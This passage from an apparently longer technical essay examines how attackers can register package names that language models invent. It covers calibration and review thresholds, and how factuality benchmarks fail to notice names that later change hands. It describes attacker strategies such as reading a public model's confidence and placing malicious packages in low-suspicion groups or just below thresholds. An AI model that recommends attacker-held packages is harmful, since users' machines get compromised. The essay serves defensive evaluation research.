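The calibration guarantee is weaker for package names because it requires that the adversary not see the forecast before acting. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) notes that calibration becomes impossible in general if the adversary also sees the random draw. An attacker can ask a public model about a name, read its confidence, and then decide whether to register the name. If the model gives every user the same figure, the attacker knows which figure the next victim will see.

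The developer could restore the calibration guarantee by having the model draw a new confidence figure at random for each user. Gupta and Ramdas offer an alternative without randomness, in which the forecaster gives a narrow range, such as 49% to 51%, and the test uses whichever end is closer to the outcome. But both methods require the outcome to be reported after each forecast, and someone who has installed malware may not notice for months.

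The larger problem is that the guarantee limits only the average error over all forecasts. A total error of $T^{2/3}$ allows a million forecasts to be off by about 10,000 outcomes. If each of those outcomes were a compromise in which users lost 10,000 units, they would lose 100 million units in total, while the average calibration error stayed at 0.01.

The guarantee also does not cover every way of selecting cases. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) explains that Foster and Vohra's work led to guarantees for checks that select cases by the forecast. Attackers instead select names by how many users will receive them and how valuable those users' computers are. A forecaster can be right about 95% of all the packages it rates at 95% and still be wrong about nearly all of the ones attackers choose.

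### Calibration within groups

A partial repair is to require calibration within each of many groups of cases, not only overall. For every group $g$ and stated confidence $v$, this means that

$$P(\text{claim is true} \mid \text{confidence} = v,\ \text{case in } g) \approx v.$$

The strict version, with many overlapping groups, is known as *multicalibration*.

Churilov's results for GPT-5.4-mini show why an overall figure can mislead. About 5.0% of the package names it gave were invented, so assigning 95% confidence to the existence of every package would be almost perfectly calibrated overall. But the rate of invented names was 5.95% for Python and 2.67% for JavaScript, and it ranged from 1.5% on one set of Stack Overflow questions to 6.3% on a set of questions written by a model.

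Hillah and colleagues found a larger gap between confidence and accuracy in their own detector. It gave its registry-based flags a confidence of about 0.97, which was close to the overall share that were right. At least 97% of those flags were right for five of the six models that wrote the code, but only 73% were right for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model invented few names and so received few flags, which is why its lower rate had little effect on the average.

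In the example of 1,000 packages, suppose 200 are for unusual tasks and include 40 of the 50 invented names. An assistant calibrated within groups would give those 200 packages a confidence of 80% and the other 800 a confidence of 98.75%. A user who checked every package below 90% would check only those 200 and find the 40 invented names. If the attacker had picked ten of the 50 invented names at random, the user would catch eight on average.

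However, an attacker who knew how the developer had formed the groups could register the ten invented names in the group of 800, and the user would catch none of them. Developers can define groups only by what they know when the model answers, and they don't yet know which names an attacker will register. How often the model repeats a name is a reasonable substitute for that knowledge.

The developer would also need to score the groups on the right event. If the developer scored whether each name exists, and the attacker registered ten names in the group of 200, the confidence for that group would rise from 80% to 85% even though the group had become dangerous.

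Rare attacks are hard to detect in small groups of packages. If a developer examines $n$ packages and finds no attack, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean packages in each group.

### Thresholds for reviewing and blocking

The best defence of calibrated confidence is that users should weigh it against the consequences of a wrong decision. Hillah and colleagues argue that a probability is more useful than a simple warning because each user can decide how much risk to accept. As an example, they suggest having a person review packages that score above 0.20 and automatically blocking those that score above 0.90.

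Such thresholds follow from a short calculation. Let $q$ be the probability that an attacker holds the package, $C$ the cost of a compromise, $r$ the cost of a review, and $b$ the cost of blocking a good package. Installing then costs $qC$ on average, reviewing costs $r$, and blocking costs $(1-q)b$. If reviewers always recognise an attack, the user should review when

$$q > \frac{r}{C}$$

and block when

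$$q > 1 - \frac{r}{b}.$$

With illustrative costs of 5 units for a review and 50 for blocking a good package, the thresholds are as follows.

| Where the package runs | Cost of a compromise | Review above | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable test machine | 25 | 20% | 90% |
| Developer's laptop | 10,000 | 0.05% | 90% |
| Company's build server | 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 90% |

With these costs, the two thresholds from Hillah and colleagues suit the disposable machine, but a review threshold of 20% would be 400 times too high on a developer's laptop.

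The right thresholds would have prevented most of the loss in the opening example. After the attack, ten of the 960 existing packages belong to the attacker, so $q$ is about 1%, well above the laptop's review threshold. Reviewing all 960 adds 4,800 units of loss, and the 40 failed installations bring the total to 4,840 instead of 100,040.

At the rates in Churilov's data, the decision is much closer. If the one package with confirmed malware was the only attack, the rate is about 1 in 55,000 and the expected loss is 0.18 units, far less than the cost of a review. If every invented name that someone registered was an attack, the rate is about 1 in 2,200 and the expected loss is 4.6 units, almost equal to the cost of a review. Whether to review every package depends partly on how many of the 22 packages that Churilov did not open were attacks.

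The thresholds also depend on the share $m$ of attacks that reviewers miss, because reviewing costs $r + qmC$. If reviewers miss one attack in ten, blocking becomes the cheapest choice on the developer's laptop at a probability of about 4.3% instead of 90%. The detector's score of 0.30 for the young package `pyzenith` would then be enough to block it, although that score is only a guess.

Software outside the model should apply the threshold, because models do not reliably apply it themselves. Wang and colleagues graded models as Kalai and colleagues propose, with stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer.

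When Wang and colleagues applied the rule themselves, using the models' stated confidence, all ten models' average scores on the hardest questions improved. GPT-5-nano's score, scaled by the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero. But all ten averages remained negative, so never answering would have scored higher. Although the rule was sound, the models' stated confidence was too high for it to work well.

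For package names, the probability is harder to estimate than the costs. A company can work out what an hour of review costs and which keys are stored on a computer. It also has to estimate, for that kind of package and user, the chance that an attacker holds the name at the time of use, which may be months after the answer. Setting a threshold can change that chance, as the theory of performative prediction would suggest, because attackers who learn the threshold can design their packages to score just below it.

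The registries' records of removed malware are probably the best starting point. A developer could check how many of the names a model suggests later appear in those records. The count would leave out unreported malware, so the developer should treat it as a minimum and set the review threshold lower than the calculation alone suggests.

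## Whether factuality evaluations notice the danger

Developers use factuality evaluations to compare models, and customers read the rankings. These evaluations use different methods to determine whether a claim is true. To compare them, suppose the right answer to a question is N, the weather-station package from the earlier example. Some months later, the owner deletes N and republishes the project as M, and a stranger registers N.

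### Fixed reference answers

The simplest tests compare the model's answer with one written in advance. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) took 1,000 questions from an earlier OpenAI test and cleaned up the reference answers. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The test measures only what a model remembers, since models that can search the web get nearly every question right.

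If the reference answer is N, a model that recommends N still scores 1 after the stranger takes it over. A model that recommends M, the safe answer, scores 0 because M contradicts the reference. Adding a warning to N doesn't raise the score, because the grader is instructed to ignore anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the reference.

The web pages behind the reference answers can also become unreliable. Haas and colleagues found that some links in the original test were invalid or irrelevant, including one to an NFT, a kind of digital collectible. They do not say whether that page had changed owners or the link had been wrong from the start.

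Many test designers avoid the problem by leaving out facts that change. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of four tests from Google. One has 2,104 questions that models must answer from memory, and each answer must be permanent or tied to a date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?". *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) sets a similar rule for its test, WikiProfile.

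This keeps the reference answers valid for longer but excludes most questions about who holds a name. An evaluation could still include a question about which package a project published in March 2026, but a programmer needs to know which one to install today.

### Documents and search results

A second FACTS test lets models use a search engine. Three people judged whether each answer was likely to change in the next five years, and Cheng and colleagues kept only the 1,884 questions whose answers all three expected to stay the same. A domain can lapse and change hands several times in five years, so a careful judge would reject most questions about domains.

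In a third test, FACTS Grounding, the model receives a document and must write a long answer based only on it. The grader checks whether the document supports the answer. A model that copied the attacker's package name from Clerk's faulty documentation would count as fully grounded, while one that replaced it with the right name from memory would break the instructions.

That is a reasonable way to test whether a model summarises a contract faithfully. It misleads only people who take a high score as evidence that the model's install commands are safe.

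In the December 2025 results, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average in the suite, 68.8%, and scored 83.8% on the search test. A model that searches well may be more likely to find a public warning about a stolen name, but the search test does not measure this.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues want tests to penalise wrong answers, and Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, do so. Models answer from memory, with instructions to abstain unless they are confident. The score is

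$$OI = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

where $c$ is the number of correct answers, $i$ the number of incorrect ones, $p$ the number that are partly correct, and $a$ the number of abstentions. A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' scheme.

Scores have risen quickly. In November 2025, the best model scored 4.8, and only three of 36 scored above zero. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 67. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so easier questions do not explain the rise.

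Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, so a score of 67 means it got about 12% wrong. It therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. The lowest such rate for any model is 4%. Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the avoidance of wrong answers 5%, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

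The penalty doesn't help with a reassigned name, because it applies only to answers the grader marks wrong. With N as the reference, a model that recommends the stranger's package gains a point and one that recommends M loses one. The penalty therefore widens the gap caused by the stale reference from one point to two.

Jackson and colleagues date most of their questions by estimating when the information needed to answer each one first became public. A test of names would also need to record when each answer stopped being true. It would need penalties of different sizes too, since their scoring penalizes a wrong package name as much as a wrong figure for the energy content of coke.

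### Reference answers that go out of date

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how many reference answers in five popular tests were out of date. They used a language model to pick out questions whose answers can change, searched the web for current answers, and calculated the share that differed:

$$DDS = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \mathbb{1}[\,y_i \neq y_i^*\,]$$

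Here $D$ is the set of questions whose answers can change, $y_i$ is the reference answer and $y_i^*$ is the current one. The results are for July 2025.

| Test | Released | Outdated answers among questions that can change |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% |

For example, SelfAware still listed China as the world's most populous country after India had overtaken it. Some of the differences must be search errors, since human checkers accepted only about 90% of a sample of the search's answers. The age of the tests alone does not explain the pattern, because the highest and lowest figures both come from tests released in 2019.

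Outdated reference answers usually make good models look worse. GPT-4o-mini's answer was current but was marked wrong against an outdated reference on 17% to 24% of these questions, depending on the test. With reassigned names, an outdated reference can also make a dangerous answer look right.

The formula above would miss many such cases. It counts a question as outdated when the old and new answers differ, as they do if the project moves from N to M and the web reports the move. But if a stranger takes over N and most web pages still recommend it, both answers are N, so the question doesn't count as outdated.

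BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and old passages seem to mislead models. Without the passages, a small Qwen model's answers matched current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched BoolQ's reference answers. With the passages, they matched the reference answers 12.2 points more often than current facts. An old installation guide may well mislead a model in the same way.

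Jiang and colleagues cite RealTime QA and FreshLLMs as projects that try to keep questions or models up to date. Updating a test would help with N only if whoever updates the reference noticed that N had a new holder. Until then, the test would count N as correct. Most of the malicious releases that Woodruff examined were available for less than a week, so a test set refreshed every quarter could miss an attack.

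A more precise approach is to attach a date to each label. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,913 claims that language models made in answer to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Three people judged each claim as of a stated date, usually the day the researchers collected the evidence. The answers to 46% of the questions could change over time.

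Under this method, N might be labeled "correct as of 15 February 2026". That label will always be true, which solves the problem of outdated references, but it does not help a user who installs N in June.

Niwa and colleagues also accept evidence only from 1,397 listed web domains and from Japanese domain types that the registry issues only to verified organisations. If a company on the list let its domain lapse, a stranger could buy it, and the stranger's pages would still count as evidence. The researchers store the passage behind each judgement, so at least the existing labels would be safe.

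### Churilov's change of method

The study of invented package names by Churilov is itself a factuality evaluation, and he has changed how it decides what is true. In versions 1 to 3, a name counted as invented if it was missing from package lists saved in 2025. For version 4, published in November 2026, he checked those names against the live registries:

1. A program looks up each name in two ways. For PyPI it uses two public interfaces, and for npm it uses the registry and a separate package database, deps.dev.
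2. It repeats both lookups at least 12 hours later.
3. It records a name as absent only if both methods report it missing both times. If they disagree, or a lookup fails, the name's status is unknown.
4. If the package exists, the program compares its creation date with the time of the model's answer. A package that is older than the answer makes the name real. If the package is newer, the name still counts as invented.

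The fourth step means that an attacker who registers an invented name after the answer can no longer make the model look more accurate.

Every model's rate of invention fell by about a fifth in version 4, and the list of names that all five models invented shrank from 127 to 104. Most of the change had nothing to do with dates. Over all five models, 1,592 of 7,955 mentions no longer counted as inventions, for these reasons:

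| Reason | Mentions removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct import name of a real package | 906 | 57% |
| Not a name that the registry would accept | 305 | 19% |
| Package already existed when the model answered | 299 | 19% |
| Status unknown | 75 | 5% |
| Other | 7 | under 1% |

The shared list changed for similar reasons. The stored data from the earlier versions contained 139 shared names instead of 127. Of the 35 that dropped out, 26 were correct import names and only five belonged to packages that already existed.

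Version 4 still counts a name as real if an attacker registered it before the model answered. Churilov checks names against records of known malware and reports the matches separately, but this check misses an attacker's package that nobody has flagged.

The correction even removes some of the worst suggestions from the count of invented names. Of the 613 npm names he checked, 77 belonged to packages older than the answers, so they were reclassified as real. These appear to include the 13 names that npm had put under a security hold. If so, about one in six of the reclassified npm names had once hosted malware.

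The live checks also skipped every name on the 2025 lists, so they could not detect any that had since lapsed and been claimed by someone else.

An evaluation could also make the opposite mistake and treat a real package name as invented. This could happen if a model correctly names a new package, the owner deletes it, and a stranger then registers the name again. PyPI's public record would show only the stranger's first upload, which is later than the answer. Churilov warns that creation dates can be too late if someone has deleted files, but his checks flagged no such case.

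### What a holder-aware test would record

A test for this danger would have to follow each name over time and record who holds it. It would need a record like this for every name that a model gives:

| What to record | Where to find it |
|---|---|
| Date of the answer and exact model version | The model provider's response |
| The project the user needs | The person who writes the question |
| Holder at the time of answer | The registry's account names, release dates and file hashes |
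| Later changes of holder | The same lookup after, say, 30, 90 and 180 days |
| How often models repeat the name | Repeated and reworded questions, put to several models |
| Cost of an error | The kind of computer or account at risk |

The model version matters because providers can change a model without changing its public name. Churilov requested DeepSeek's model under a general name that was supposed to refer to V3.2, but data returned during the same period contained a different identifier.

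Without a record of the intended project, the test could not detect that a user who needed `tabula-py` got `tabula`. The evaluator should also save the holder's details on the day of the answer, because the registry may not keep them. Hillah and colleagues date their copy of the registry data and warn that a package's profile may change. A list of known malware cannot replace these records, since neither of the two young packages their detector flagged was on such a list. Both packages may be legitimate, and a record of the holder would let a later reader check whether the holder had changed.

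Niwa and colleagues offer a partial model for weighting errors by how serious they are. They label each claim as a direct answer to the question, a side remark or irrelevant. All six language models they tested as fact-checkers were less accurate on direct answers than on side remarks, by 4 to 12 percentage points, though the gap was statistically significant for only three. Side remarks were more than twice as common as direct answers, so the overall average hid the gap. A package name in an install command should likewise count for more than one mentioned in passing.

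From these records, an evaluator could calculate the expected loss at any date $t$:

$$L(t) = \sum_j m_j\,c_j(t)$$

where $m_j$ is the number of answers that give name $j$, and $c_j(t)$ is the cost to a user who acts on it at that date. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. As before, a failed installation costs 1 unit and a compromised computer 10,000. A useless but harmless package also costs 1.

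| What the name leads to | Answers | Loss at the time of answer | Loss six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right package throughout | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| The right package, then a new holder's | 60 | 0 | 60 to 600,000 |
| Nothing throughout | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 100 to 600,040 |

This model would score 96% on both dates with a fixed reference answer or an existence check, but would fall from 96% to 90% on the holder-aware test. The range of losses is so wide because nobody has inspected the new holder's packages. If all 60 answers give the same name, inspecting one package would resolve that uncertainty, which is another reason to record how often each name appears.

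Some attacks would still escape. In the ctx case, the attacker got into the existing owner's account, so neither the name nor the recorded holder changed. The file hashes would change, but they also change with every legitimate release. Hillah and colleagues point out that checking names can also miss an attack when a genuine package installs other packages that an attacker has tampered with.

### Cost, repeatability and secrecy

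The lookups for a test like this would be inexpensive to repeat, even though the test would never be finished. Churilov checked 2,464 names in rounds of 81 and 66 minutes, sending no more than one request per second to each server, and none of his 14,821 requests met a rate limit or server error. A monthly check would take little more than an hour of computer time. A program could also do the extra lookups needed to follow all the real packages.

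About 5,300 of the 199,840 answers in his study contained an invented name. Asking for each of those answers ten more times to measure repetition would add about $300 at the prices he paid.

Human review is the expensive part. Niwa and colleagues spent about $7.50 per claim on human judgement, so reviewing all 2,464 names at that price would cost roughly $18,500. But people would need to review only the names that somebody had registered since the 2025 lists or that had changed owners. Churilov's checks found 186 such names, which would cost about $1,400 to review at the same price. The real cost would be higher, because inspecting a suspicious package safely takes more skill than comparing a claim with a web page, but a company that ranks models for a living could still afford it.

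A more difficult objection is that the test may not be repeatable. If the right answer depends on the date, two laboratories that run the test a month apart may get different scores for the same model. An evaluator can deal with this by publishing one score fixed at the time of answer and another that is updated as names change hands. Anyone could recompute the fixed score from a saved log like Churilov's, which recorded the time, the status code and a hash of every registry response.

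A fixed list doesn't guarantee repeatable results, either. When he rechecked his earlier versions, he could not reproduce the count of 127 shared names from his stored data, and the published rates were slightly wrong. Rankings also change for other reasons, as they did when Artificial Analysis removed at least half of its questions and most models' scores fell.

The most serious objection is that a list of names that models often invent, showing which are unclaimed, would help attackers. The accidental publication of Churilov's list had no visible effect, but that experiment was too small to show that publication is safe. In version 4 he prints no invented name that an outsider could register. He publishes the code and totals, and gives the models' raw answers only to researchers whose identity he has verified.

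Other evaluators keep some test questions secret, mainly to stop developers from training models on them. Cheng and colleagues split each FACTS test they describe into a public and a private part, and leave the scoring to Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform. Secrecy need not make the results hard to trust. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between scores on its public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points. A test that accounts for who holds each name could publish the questions whose answers involve only safely held names and keep the rest private. Scores on the two parts might agree less closely than they do for general knowledge, since the private part would contain the names most likely to change hands.

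Evaluators should also give the registries the list before publishing any results, so that the registries can block the names. This can be difficult. When Churilov tried to warn npm in April 2026, its security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support site sent him to a bug-bounty programme unsuited to academic disclosures. He took the npm names to the security company Socket instead.
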